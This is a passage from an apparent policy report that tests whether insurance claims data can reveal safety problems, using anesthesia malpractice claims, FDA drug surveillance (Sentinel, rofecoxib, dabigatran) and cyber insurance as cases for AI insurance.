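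A voluntary system for reporting errors could easily have missed this, because the staff had made no obvious error to report. A hospital that saw one such death might have attributed it to bad luck. If insurers had supplied only a code for "cardiac arrest", nobody could have picked out the 14 cases or seen what they had in common. Finding the pattern required enough detailed files in one place, but not a count of all the patients who had received anesthesia.

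Researchers could draw an explanation from the claims but could not use them to test it, and sometimes they found no explanation at all. In claims involving children, they often could not tell why a child's heart had stopped. In 1994 the project and the American Academy of Pediatrics' anesthesiology section therefore set up a registry of such cases. By 1999, 63 institutions had reported nearly 300 cardiac arrests from more than a million anesthetics. Researchers could not have calculated this rate of 2.7 per 10,000 from the claims alone, because claims data do not include the total number of anesthetics given.

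### Breathing problems and the two monitors

In Posner's count, breathing problems accounted for 36% of 667 claims from the 1970s but 14% of 1,784 claims from the 1990s. A later review, *Closed claims' analysis* (Metzner, Posner and colleagues, 2011), put the share at 17% of 5,230 claims for events from 1990 to 2007.

Two monitors can warn of many of these problems. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. If a doctor puts the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe, the capnograph detects little or no carbon dioxide, so the doctor can move the tube before the patient runs out of oxygen.

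In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, Tinker, Dull and colleagues (1989) had reviewers judge whether more monitoring would have prevented the injuries in 1,175 closed claims from 17 insurers. In the 1,097 cases with enough information to judge, the reviewers thought more monitoring could have prevented 31.5% of the injuries, or about 346. In 93% of the preventable cases, they thought an oximeter and a capnograph together could have prevented the injury. The preventable injuries cost insurers 11 times as much as the others.

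The reviewers had the benefit of hindsight. They were asked to consider any device available when they read the file, even if the hospital could not have had it at the time of the operation. That is a reasonable way to estimate what new equipment could achieve, but it gives little evidence of whether the doctors had been careless. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended. The typical case they judged preventable was a death, while the others typically involved much milder injuries. Monitors that detect a lack of oxygen should prevent mostly severe injuries, but people who know that a patient died may also be quicker to decide that the death was preventable.

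Among the project's own researchers, Cheney called the reviewers' reliability acceptable, but Metzner and colleagues wrote that reviewers agreed poorly on whether care had been appropriate. Hiding the outcome from reviewers might reduce the bias, though some researchers think reviewers need to know the outcome to reach adequate agreement.

### Whether the standards followed the findings

The society issued its first monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published its main findings. A year later, Robert Caplan presented preliminary results on breathing claims, according to *Safety Highlighted At ASA in Atlanta*, from the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. The 1986 standards only recommended the newer monitors. The society made oximetry standard in a 1989 revision and added carbon dioxide monitoring shortly afterward, according to OpenAnesthesia, an educational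 website. Tinker and colleagues published their paper in October 1989, and the full analysis of breathing claims appeared in 1990.

The standards came first, and the stricter requirements followed once the project had evidence. Cheney says the society's standards committee considered the findings, which were then the only substantial national evidence, but does not claim that the standards depended on them. Others were already making the case for monitors. APSF's *Monitoring Seen Cost-Effective in Injury Prevention* describes a separate 1988 analysis that used the cost of injuries to argue for an equipment standard.

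The project more clearly contributed to the society's 1993 guideline on difficult airways, which covers patients in whom doctors struggle to place a breathing tube. Claims showed that doctors needed better strategies for these patients, and a safety committee then recommended writing the guideline. Metzner and colleagues later found that repeated attempts to insert the tube in an emergency were associated with death and brain damage. They advised making a surgical opening in the airway early instead.

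The best evidence that monitors helped comes from comparing different kinds of breathing claims. Among claims for death and brain damage, those for inadequate ventilation fell after the monitors came into use, and those for tubes misplaced in the esophagus fell less. Claims for difficult intubation, which neither monitor makes easier, stayed about as common. If better training or healthier patients had caused the whole improvement, claims for difficult intubation would probably have fallen too. Cheney warns that closed claims cannot prove the monitors were responsible. Researchers could make this comparison only because the reviewers had recorded how each injury happened.

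### The claim of a tenfold fall in deaths

Recent proposals for AI insurance use the project as a model. Trout and colleagues write that anesthesia killed about one patient in 10,000 during the 1970s and one in 100,000 two decades later, and that the work of the project and of mutual insurers is "widely regarded as a major driver" of the decline.

Researchers disagree about how much anesthesia mortality fell. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) reviewed death rates published from 1966 to 2000, added data from two university practices, and concluded that mortality had been roughly stable in recent decades. In the data from those practices, errors by anesthesia staff contributed to 14 deaths in about 184,000 anesthetics, or 1 in 13,000. That is nearly eight times the rate Trout and colleagues give for the 1990s.

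Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define an anesthesia death. One of the lowest published rates, about 1 in 200,000, counted only deaths during surgery that were caused solely by anesthesia, and only among fairly healthy patients. Comparing that rate with a broader count from an earlier decade would show a large improvement even if nothing had changed. Lagasse's evidence also has weaknesses. It includes only 14 deaths at two practices, and care could have improved without lowering the death rate if surgeons were operating on sicker patients.

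The claims database cannot show whether anesthesia became safer. Posner found that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of success. But the number of these severe claims in the database rose from about 370 to about 570. Anesthesia had probably not become more dangerous. The project started in 1984 and had to collect the earlier claims retrospectively, so it may have found fewer of them. The percentage of severe claims can also fall because patients make more claims for minor injuries. Nobody can correct for either problem without knowing how many anesthetics the insured doctors gave.

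Some improvement seems likely, since premiums fell as well, but it had several possible causes. Pierce, the society president who had started the project, called them "hotly debated" in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*. He gave much of the credit to standards and monitors, but also listed better training, more qualified practitioners and greater interest in managing risk. *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (Gaba, 2000) also points to the stronger doctors the specialty attracted as it became more technical. New drugs that wear off faster, such as propofol, arrived in the same period.

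The project probably helped to spread monitoring and improve the care of difficult airways. This evidence does not show that deaths fell tenfold, or that the project caused most of such a fall.

### What the premium cuts rewarded

Trout and colleagues also write that insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the practices the project had developed. The figures come from *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990), which lists discounts by state. In Massachusetts the discount was 15% or 20%, depending on the type of policy, and in Kansas it was 25%. In Texas it started at 6% in 1987 and later rose to 25%. Insurers gave most of these discounts for following the society's monitoring standards or using the two monitors. Turpin's article does not mention the Closed Claims Project.

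A separate fall in premiums began too early for the standards to explain much of it. One California insurer charged anesthesiologists 58% more than its average doctor in 1976 but 17% less by 1987, according to figures in APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*. The society's standards were only a year old by then, and insurers set prices largely from claims for earlier injuries.

The drop in Massachusetts claims looks more impressive, but accounts conflict. According to Turpin, the state's malpractice insurance pool averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen before its discount program began in July 1987. Pierce reports 27 major claims in the 18 months to the end of 1986, or 18 a year. They may have counted different things. Both say the pool received none in 1988. Patients often take a year or more to make a claim, so if the drop was real, care had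 probably begun to improve before the discounts.

### Five years from injury to database

An injury takes five years on average to reach the database, and a claim can take more than ten years to close. At that pace, a failure by an AI agent in December 2026 would appear around the end of 2031, by which time the company might have replaced the agent several times. Getting access to the data can add to the delay. In early 2026, ASA's *Exploratory Data Analysis Request Form* offered data for 2005 to 2018 but said the society was not granting research requests.

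Insurer participation has also shrunk. In 1999 Cheney counted 35 participating insurance organizations, which covered about 14,500 of the country's 23,000 practicing anesthesiologists. By 2011 the participating companies covered only about a third of anesthesiologists, and by 2017 only 16 companies took part. Participation fell even though insurers contribute little beyond access to their files, since the society pays for the project and its members review the claims.

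Most injuries never enter the database. Of the 14 deaths in Lagasse's data, only three had led to legal action within a year. Minor injuries are even less likely to appear, because insurers often drop small claims without a full investigation, and the project excludes claims for damaged teeth.

Even so, the files have continued to show where new dangers are emerging. Claims involving monitored anesthesia care, in which patients usually receive sedation rather than general anesthesia, rose from 2% of the total in the 1980s to 10% in the 2000s. Doctors might simply have been using it more, but the files also described patients who received too much sedative while nobody adequately monitored their breathing, often outside an operating room. A hospital could act on that information without knowing how often such injuries occurred.

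Hospitals could review failures of medical AI without waiting for a lawsuit. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals hold structured reviews of errors and near misses involving AI, preserve the facts and perhaps share anonymized cases. Such reviews could be much faster than closed claims and include events that harmed nobody, but they would still not show how often the AI worked safely. Health insurers' billing records come closer to showing this for drugs, because they include patients who took a drug and came to no harm.

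## Drug safety: health insurance claims against voluntary reports

Researchers have compared insurance records with voluntary reports most directly when studying drug side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both. Health records could probably have exposed the danger of the painkiller rofecoxib years before voluntary reports did. But Sentinel, the FDA's system for searching such records, has mostly tested suspicions that arose elsewhere.

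A health insurance claim is essentially a bill. Suppose a 70-year-old woman collects a new blood thinner in March, and the pharmacy bills her insurer. In June she goes to the hospital with a bleeding stomach, and the hospital bills the insurer too, with a diagnosis code. Nobody has accused anyone of a mistake, and perhaps nobody suspects the drug, but the insurer has both events on file, along with the records of everyone else it insures who took the drug and did not bleed. Malpractice claims for anesthesia injuries, by contrast, exist only if a patient demands money, and they take five years on average to reach researchers.

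### Reports from people who suspect a drug

Patients and doctors who suspect a side effect can send the FDA a short form. The Institute of Medicine's *Emerging Safety Science* (2008) put the number of these reports at more than 400,000 a year. The FDA says it moved the reports to a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on March 11, 2026.

The reports need a lot of cleaning. The older database contained about 300,000 names for some 3,000 ingredients, because people misspelled drug names or included the dose. Roughly one report in ten was a duplicate. Someone who takes drugs from three companies and falls ill can generate three reports, one through each company.

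Voluntary reports don't include the number of people who took each drug, so analysts compare the reports about one drug with the reports about others. If 3% of the reports about a drug mention stroke, compared with 1% for other drugs, the drug has three times as many stroke reports as expected. The drug may be causing strokes, or the people who take it may already be more likely to have them. Similarly, a comparison that doesn't adjust for age links childhood vaccines to sudden infant death, because infants get the vaccines at the age when such deaths occur. Analysts can adjust for age, but they can't easily adjust for doctors' decisions about whether to file a report.

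Voluntary reports work best for detecting harms that are rare and unusual. Cisapride, a stomach medicine, and erythromycin, an antibiotic, each had about 20 times the expected number of reports of one unusual heart rhythm. Reports involving both drugs were nearly 230 times the expected number. Doctors who see that rhythm are likely to wonder whether a drug caused it, but they usually have no reason to wonder that about a heart attack in an elderly patient.

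### Searching records without moving them

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that would look for harms in health records without waiting for someone to report them. By April 2024, the resulting system, Sentinel, could search records for 128.7 million people with current coverage, and older records for many more, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

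Private and public insurers first convert their data into a common format. When the FDA has a question, the Operations Center writes a program and sends it to them. Each insurer keeps control of its patients' records, runs the program on them, and returns a summary. The center then combines the summaries. If one insurer finds 12 bleeds in 9,000 patient-years of treatment and another finds 5 in 3,000, the center can report 17 in 12,000, or about 1.4 per 1,000.

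This arrangement avoids much of the trouble State Farm had with its tire reports, from which it removed customers' details. Sentinel leaves such details where they are, and the FDA can retrieve the medical histories behind a suspicious result.

The Sentinel Initiative says its standard tools often produce an answer in months, while a custom study could take several years. But the records can already be old when a query is sent. In June 2014, Mini-Sentinel, the system's pilot version, sent 15 data partners a query about bleeding that covered treatment only up to June 2013. Sentinel now has a subset of data that insurers refresh more often.

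### Checking the records every month

An analyst monitoring a new drug wants to check the records every month, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the drug is harmless and the analyst tests the growing data 20 times, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

Sequential testing sets a stricter threshold, so that the risk over the whole monitoring period stays at 5%. One common version starts with the number of harms the analyst would expect if the drug were no worse than the alternative. Call that number e, and call the number that has actually occurred n. Whenever n is larger than e, the analyst calculates a score:

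score = n × ln(n/e) − (n − e)

The score measures how much better a raised risk explains the count than chance does. Suppose the analyst plans to watch a painkiller until the expected number of heart attacks reaches ten. The threshold for a signal is then about 3.5. When four heart attacks are expected, ten produce a score of 3.2 and no signal, while eleven produce 4.1 and a signal. An analyst who tested only once, at that moment, would have needed nine, so being able to test at any time raises the number required by two.

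Brown and colleagues' *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tried this on old records from nine health plans. It tested five pairs of a drug and a harm the drug was already known to cause, and two pairs with no such link. The drugs included the painkillers rofecoxib and naproxen. Four of the five known harms produced a signal, 13 to 39 months after monitoring began, and neither of the unlinked pairs did. Rofecoxib was on sale for about 64 months, so even a signal after 39 months would have left about two years to act.

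Two harmless pairs are too few to establish how often the method raises false alarms. The researchers also knew which harm to look for with each drug, so their task was far easier than discovering an unknown harm.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, entered the market in May 1999. Its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million people had taken it. Several teams have since examined when health records from insurers and other sources would have shown the risk.

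| Source | First signal | Timing against the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Seven European health databases | Third quarter of 2000 | About 4 years before |
| British family doctors' records, comparing patients with their own past | 2 years after launch | More than 3 years before |
| The same records, comparing patients with similar patients | 3 years after launch | More than 2 years before |
| The World Health Organization's voluntary reports | Last quarter of 2004 | Just after |

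The first and last rows come from *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018). The voluntary database received 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. About 93% of those heart attacks happened before the drug was withdrawn from the market, but people reported them afterward. Reports jumped in 2006 and again in 2008, years after the withdrawal, and the researchers wonder whether lawyers encouraged people to file them. Complaints about Firestone tires rose similarly once the tires were in the news.

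A four-year lead probably overstates the health databases' advantage. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for other differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who did not, and their estimate of the risk fell from almost five times normal in 2000 to about twice normal later. Getting access to the data could also have taken six months to a year. The researchers searched the voluntary reports for three diagnostic terms, including "acute myocardial infarction" but apparently not plain "myocardial infarction", a more obvious label for a heart attack. They may therefore have missed some earlier reports filed under that term.

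The British results come from *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). The faster method compared patients' rofecoxib use in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their own use in earlier periods. This removes the effect of fixed differences between patients. But use of a new drug tends to grow, so patients can be more likely to have taken rofecoxib in recent months than in earlier ones even if it does no harm. The slower method does not have this problem, so its date is safer to rely on.

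Even a count of hospital admissions might have helped. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were unusually high in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, and that the excess disappeared within a month after the drug was withdrawn. But the study's threshold was low enough that chance alone would probably push a monthly count over it two or three times in nine years.

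An earlier signal might not have led to the drug's removal any sooner, because a randomized trial had already found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of patients on naproxen in 2000. According to *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), the prevailing explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The label carried no warning about heart attacks until April 2002. Health records could have helped to settle whether that explanation was right. The comparison in the European databases was between people on rofecoxib and people not taking it, most of whom were presumably not taking naproxen either, so naproxen could hardly explain the difference.

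### Dabigatran

Voluntary reports can also exaggerate a danger. In October 2010, the FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner, as an alternative to warfarin, which doctors had used for nearly 60 years. All blood thinners can cause bleeding. The FDA received an unusually high rate of reports of serious and fatal bleeding with dabigatran, higher than for warfarin over the same period (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013, *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*). The trial that supported the approval had found no significant difference in bleeding between the two drugs.

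The FDA first looked for signs that doctors were giving dabigatran to the wrong patients and found none, according to NEJM Journal Watch (2013). It then used Mini-Sentinel to count hospital diagnoses of bleeding in the gut or brain among new users of dabigatran and warfarin, from dabigatran's approval to the end of 2011. Bleeding was no more common with dabigatran than with warfarin. Gut bleeding occurred in dabigatran users at a rate of 1.6 per 100,000 days of treatment, or about 6 a year for every 1,000 patients.

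The most likely reason for the surge is that doctors reported the two drugs differently. They were used to seeing bleeds on warfarin, so they were more likely to report a bleed on dabigatran, which was new and in the newspapers. If doctors reported one in ten bleeds on dabigatran and one in a hundred on warfarin, dabigatran would look ten times as dangerous even if the true rates were equal. AI incident databases probably have the same bias toward new products, since journalists also prefer to cover what is new.

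However, the first analysis of insurance records did not settle the question. A later study followed 9,404 Medicare patients with an average age of 75, according to NEJM Journal Watch. I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014) reports that 9% of those on dabigatran had major bleeding, compared with 5.9% on warfarin. After adjustment, the risk of major bleeding was 58% higher on dabigatran. However, the risk of bleeding inside the skull was 68% lower. The FDA's Medicare analysis was more reassuring and found fewer strokes, brain bleeds and deaths among people on dabigatran, according to MDedge's *Dabigatran raises major bleeding risk*.

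These results conflict less than they appear to. Dabigatran seems to cause less bleeding in the brain and, at least in older patients, more elsewhere. A single code for "bleeding" would have hidden that difference, and an average over all ages could hide the danger to the oldest patients. The first query was also a quick, single run of a standard program, and such programs can adjust only partly for differences between patients. The voluntary reports greatly overstated the danger, but some of it may have been real.

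### Who finds the new harms

Most of Sentinel's work resembles the dabigatran query, in which insurers' records help test a suspicion raised elsewhere. One recent example began with a published account of a single infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on a beta-blocker, a heart medicine that doctors also use for some birthmarks. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children were taking beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell this low. It then combined the results with other evidence and changed the labels for the whole class of drugs.

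Sentinel can also search without a particular side effect in mind. A program called TreeScan checks thousands of diagnoses for any that are unexpectedly common after people start a drug. The FDA tried it on three drugs in 2022 and on five more by the end of 2024. For semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, it flagged nausea, which doctors already knew about, and obesity, which is a reason people take the drug. Across all these searches, two alerts seemed worth a formal look, and the FDA closed both without a full evaluation. The searches had yet to find a new danger, though Sentinel Operations Center staff can fairly call that reassuring about the drugs. The searches are also slow to start, because the pilots required at least 25,000 new users of each drug.

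Voluntary reports still produce most of the leads. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) counted 603 potential signals that the FDA had drawn from its voluntary database between 2008 and 2019. The FDA had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those led to regulatory action, usually a new warning on the label. Sentinel had published a relevant assessment for only four of the 76 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015 that the study examined more closely, and none of the four assessments supported the FDA's action. Four is a tiny sample, and a label change does not prove that the drug caused the harm, but these numbers offer little evidence that insurance records have replaced voluntary reports.

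### Harms that Sentinel could not study

The FDA has to decide whether Sentinel's data would be sufficient before it can require a drug company to run certain safety studies. From 2016 to 2021, the data were insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns (about 60%), according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). For 2022 to 2024, the Operations Center lists the reasons the data were insufficient, leaving out some concerns about pregnancy. A concern can appear in more than one row.

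| Why the data were insufficient | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| No test results or similar clinical measurements | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes could not identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| Nobody had validated a way to find the condition from its codes | 25 |
| The study needed information from doctors' notes | 25 |
| The records did not follow patients for long enough | 25 |
| The study needed another source, such as death records | 21 |
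| No record of over-the-counter medicines | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

These figures probably make Sentinel look worse than it is, because the FDA usually records its reasons only when it is about to require a study from the company. Even so, the last row shows that size was almost never the problem, since the system covers well over a hundred million people. Adding more insurers would not have helped if their records lacked the same details.

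Cancer is hard to track in claims data because it can take years to develop, and people change insurers in the meantime. Some rare infections are hard to identify because the diagnosis codes are not precise enough. For one brain infection, a method of searching the codes was right about 90% of the time, but the FDA wanted something more exact for patients with multiple sclerosis.

The FDA has responded by linking claims to medical records, which contain test results and doctors' notes. The linked data cover about 25 million people, a fraction of those in the full system. Anyone pooling AI claims would face a similar choice between many records with little detail and fewer records with more.

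### What would carry over to AI

The easiest part to copy is the way Sentinel handles confidential data. Insurers could agree on a format for AI losses, keep the files themselves and return only totals. They would first have to convert their records, which is tedious, and someone would have to pay for it. Sequential testing would also work if the insurers could estimate how many losses to expect.

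A pharmacy has to name the drug it sold in order to get paid, but few insurance records name the AI model involved. If a hospital uses AI to help read a scan, its bill will identify the scan and the diagnosis, but seldom the model and almost never the version. Similarly, the insurer of the bookkeeping firm whose agent paid the wrong suppliers has a claim for a professional error. It also insures many firms whose agents made no such mistake, but it may not know which of them use the same agent. Without that information, an analyst can't count the failures or the users of any one model.

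Insurers could ask for the model's name when they sell or renew a policy, though a firm may change models the following month. Claims data would still miss most use of free chatbots, just as health insurance claims miss medicines that patients buy for cash. Even where the records named the model, they would mostly contain losses that someone had blamed on another party. Health insurers receive a hospital bill for a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects a drug caused it, and AI harms have no general equivalent of that bill.

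## Cyber insurance: why two decades of claims taught so little

Insurers have sold separate policies against cyberattacks since about 2000. Nearly two decades of claims did not prepare them for the ransomware attacks of 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded money to unlock them. The insurers' records showed what each attack had cost but seldom how the attackers had got in, largely because lawyers, often from firms the insurers had picked, kept the causes from being written down.

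### Policies for stolen data

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone stole their personal information. Many of the people notified then sued. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace the growth of cyber insurance to these lawsuits. They cite a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they add that most early policies covered only data breaches, because companies had to report them, which gave insurers some data.

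In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Government and industry hoped that cyber insurers would do for computers what fire insurers had done for buildings. Insurers would learn from their claims which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They could also revise their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

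The number of cyber policies in force at US-based insurers grew from 2.1 million in 2016 to 4 million in 2020, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021).

### Why the surge was a surprise

In 2020, standalone cyber policies cost insurers 73 cents in losses and legal defense for every dollar of premium. The average for the previous five years was 42 cents, according to Fitch figures in Carrier Management (2021). The average payment on a closed claim rose from $145,000 to $359,000 in one year.

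Prices had barely changed by then. The table uses figures from NAIC's 2021 report and *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The average price is premiums divided by the number of policies.

| Year | Premiums, US-based insurers | Policies in force | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.3 billion | 3.3 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.8 billion | 4.0 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | 3.7 million | $1,290 |
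| 2022 | $7.3 billion | 3.9 million | $1,860 |
| 2023 | $7.2 billion | 4.4 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion | 4.4 million | $1,620 |

Insurers would presumably have raised prices before 2021 if they had expected the ransomware attacks. The averages are rough because they mix large standalone policies with cheap cyber coverage added to other policies. In 2024 this added coverage made up 55% of policies but only 4% of premiums.

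Claims for stolen data were a poor guide to ransomware, and attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defenses. Many employees also worked from home with weaker security during the pandemic, as the rating agency AM Best points out in Reinsurance News. Nobody had a reliable count of the attacks. NAIC's 2021 report cites one source for a 62% rise in ransomware since 2019 and another for a 400% rise in 2020 alone, without reconciling them.

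The surge would have been hard to predict but should have been easier to notice early. An insurer can see that ransomware claims have doubled without knowing how the attackers got in, because the ransom demand is part of the claim. If insurers had used a common code for ransomware and pooled their counts each month, they might have caught the increase in 2019. But the form they sent to state regulators was annual and covered the number of claims, premiums, losses and expenses, not the causes of claims.

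With an early count of attacks, insurers would have known to raise prices. To tell customers how to prevent the attacks, they also needed to know what had gone wrong at each company.

### From the hotline to the missing report

Suppose attackers lock a retailer's files after getting in through an old employee account that needed only a password. The retailer's other accounts had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

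The retailer calls its insurer's hotline, and a lawyer answers. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that law firms typically run these hotlines. The lawyer recommends a firm of technical investigators from the insurer's panel, a list of companies whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. Panel firms often charge about 30% less than usual in return for a steady supply of work.

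The lawyer then hires the investigators on the retailer's behalf, under a contract stating that their work will help the lawyer give legal advice. People who sue an American company can demand its documents, a process called discovery, but two protections limit what they can get. Attorney-client privilege protects communications that a lawyer needs to advise a client, including some with outside consultants. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The retailer would have had a weaker claim to either protection if it had hired the investigators itself to repair its network.

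These protections may not hold. In 2020 a court ruled that the bank Capital One could not withhold an investigator's report on its data breach from the people suing it. The sums at stake can be large. California lets plaintiffs seek $100 to $750 for each affected resident, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so a breach involving 100,000 Californians could lead to a demand for $10 million to $75 million.

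During the investigation, the lawyer joins the calls about how the retailer set up its security and discourages people from putting early findings in emails. The investigators soon find the old account. They would normally write a report explaining how the attackers used it and recommending that the retailer check its other accounts. But a plaintiff could use that report to argue that the retailer was careless. If it listed nine improvements and the retailer made only three, a plaintiff could cite the other six as evidence after the next attack.

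The lawyer therefore asks for no report, or for a few slides with only the basic facts. Lawyers who do allow a report often edit it. One investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to describe a server as vulnerable.

On a phone call, the lawyer answers the insurer's factual questions about how far the attack spread and what the retailer has done since, but sends nothing in writing. One broker said that lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. Another insurance employee called the process "a game of telephone", because the findings pass through several people before they reach the insurer.

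The insurer then pays the claim, usually without requiring the findings. Its file contains the date, the type of attack, and the bills for the ransom, the lawyer and the investigators, but it may not mention the old account. If the retailer's customers sue, the court records probably won't mention it either, because many such cases settle before discovery.

The insurer has its own reason to accept this arrangement, since its policy would also pay for the lawsuit. A written report could help it choose safer customers, but could also increase what it owes on this claim. It might also lose business if it demanded more information than its competitors did.

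### What 69 people told the researchers

Most of this account comes from 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) uses the same interviews as *Lessons Lost*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

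In the main group of 23 lawyers, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, and one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

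These percentages are individual estimates, and the researchers warn that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. People who dislike the system may also have been more willing to talk. But the researchers reached 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two of the insurers they studied, and they asked participants to correct their findings. The security company CrowdStrike separately reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020, which suggests the practice was widespread.

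Insurers' loss of information because of the fear of lawsuits may be largely an American problem. Woods told The Stack that the extreme form was much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. Comparing British and American claims files would be a good way to test how much information insurers lose for this reason.

The interviewees disagreed about how much the missing reports mattered. Some lawyers said that investigators' recommendations were often obvious, or were advertisements for the investigators' other services. Many attacks do still exploit weak passwords, outdated software and other basic faults, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group. But without the reports, an insurer that knows the usual faults can't tell which one has suddenly become more common.

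Some insurers also would not have known what to do with the reports. Pricing staff wanted them, but claims staff were less interested, and one insurance employee said insurers mostly didn't know how to read them. Ransomware losses forced another insurer to rewrite its rules in 2020, and an underwriter there said the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data".

The lawyers may have had the best overview of the causes. One law firm was on the panels of about 80% of the insurers that Woods and colleagues examined, and some firms handled thousands of incidents a year. These firms probably heard about more attacks than most insurers did, but they had promised to keep the details confidential.

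Malpractice lawsuits had the opposite effect on the anesthesia files, adding medical records and experts' opinions to them. But a hospital already has a patient's chart before anyone sues, while a full explanation of a cyberattack may never exist unless the victim pays someone to write it.

A few insurers have pushed for more information. A foreign insurer got the report by refusing to pay the claim until it arrived. Another drafted a policy that required customers to hand over every report their investigators produced, but had not yet put it into general use. A third talked to customers after paying their claims, hoping they would speak more freely. They often didn't, even though the insurer sometimes refused to renew the policies of those who held back.

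### Pooling files that lack the cause

After the 2012 meeting, a working group convened by Homeland Security proposed a repository to which companies could report cyber incidents anonymously. Insurers set up their own data pool only after the ransomware surge. In June 2021 seven of them founded CyberAcuView, a jointly owned company, according to Insurance Journal's *7 Major Cyber Insurers Form Company to Coordinate Cyber Analysis, Risk Mitigation* (2021). Six of the seven were among the ten largest cyber insurers in the country. Lawyers review the company's work for antitrust problems.

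CyberAcuView pools its members' data and shares the combined analysis with them, according to Trout and colleagues. It also collects data on losses for a public index it launched with Perils, a Swiss supplier of catastrophe data. The index includes attacks that affect several insurers and cost the industry more than $500 million, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The index is useful to investors and reinsurers, but people will usually have noticed an event of that size long before it appears there.

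Verisk runs a second pool, the Cyber Data Exchange. If most insurers join only one of the two, each pool will hold data on only part of the market.

Even a single complete pool of claims would lack any causes that its members never recorded. Insurers still have no common way to classify cyber data, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2025, updated April 2026). Many also use old computer systems that would need expensive changes before staff could enter details such as how an attacker got in. An insurer that learned about the retailer's old account might therefore be able to record it only in the adjuster's notes.

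Claim counts can also overstate the number of attacks. In 2024, insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment and 9,941 with payment. Excess policies, which pay only when a loss is too large for the policy beneath them, accounted for 10,802 of the unpaid claims and 514 of the paid ones. Companies probably notify their excess insurers as a precaution, so one attack can appear as two or more claims. A pool would have to match these claims to count the attacks.

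Most cyber losses never reach a pool at all. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of them.

### Linking safeguards to claims

An insurer could find out which safeguards work by comparing claims from companies with and without them. But the Academy of Actuaries reports that there is still little data linking a company's security to its chance of an attack.

Insurers learn about safeguards mainly from questionnaires, and companies' answers can be wrong. The furniture retailer would have answered "yes" when asked whether it used multi-factor authentication, forgetting the old account. Suppose the safeguard prevents 80% of attacks when a company installs it everywhere and none when the company misses an account. If 40% of the companies that answered "yes" had missed one, the safeguard would appear to prevent only 48% of attacks. An investigator's report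 would have let the insurer correct its record of the retailer.

Careful companies also tend to adopt several safeguards at once, so it is hard to tell which one reduced claims. HLDI had the same problem with bundles of features on Mazdas, but it could get a list of each car's features from the manufacturer. No manufacturer can supply such a list for a company's computer network.

### The case against relying on insurers

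Schwarcz and Wolff use this history to argue that policymakers should not count on liability and insurance to make AI safe.

1. If the law makes AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause, the companies will buy insurance against it. Insurers will then help decide which safeguards they need.
2. Insurers need data on past incidents to do this well. Companies hid most cyber incidents because few laws required them to report any, and old incidents were a poor guide to new attacks.
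3. Insurers must also be able to tell careful customers from careless ones. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires and mostly set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.
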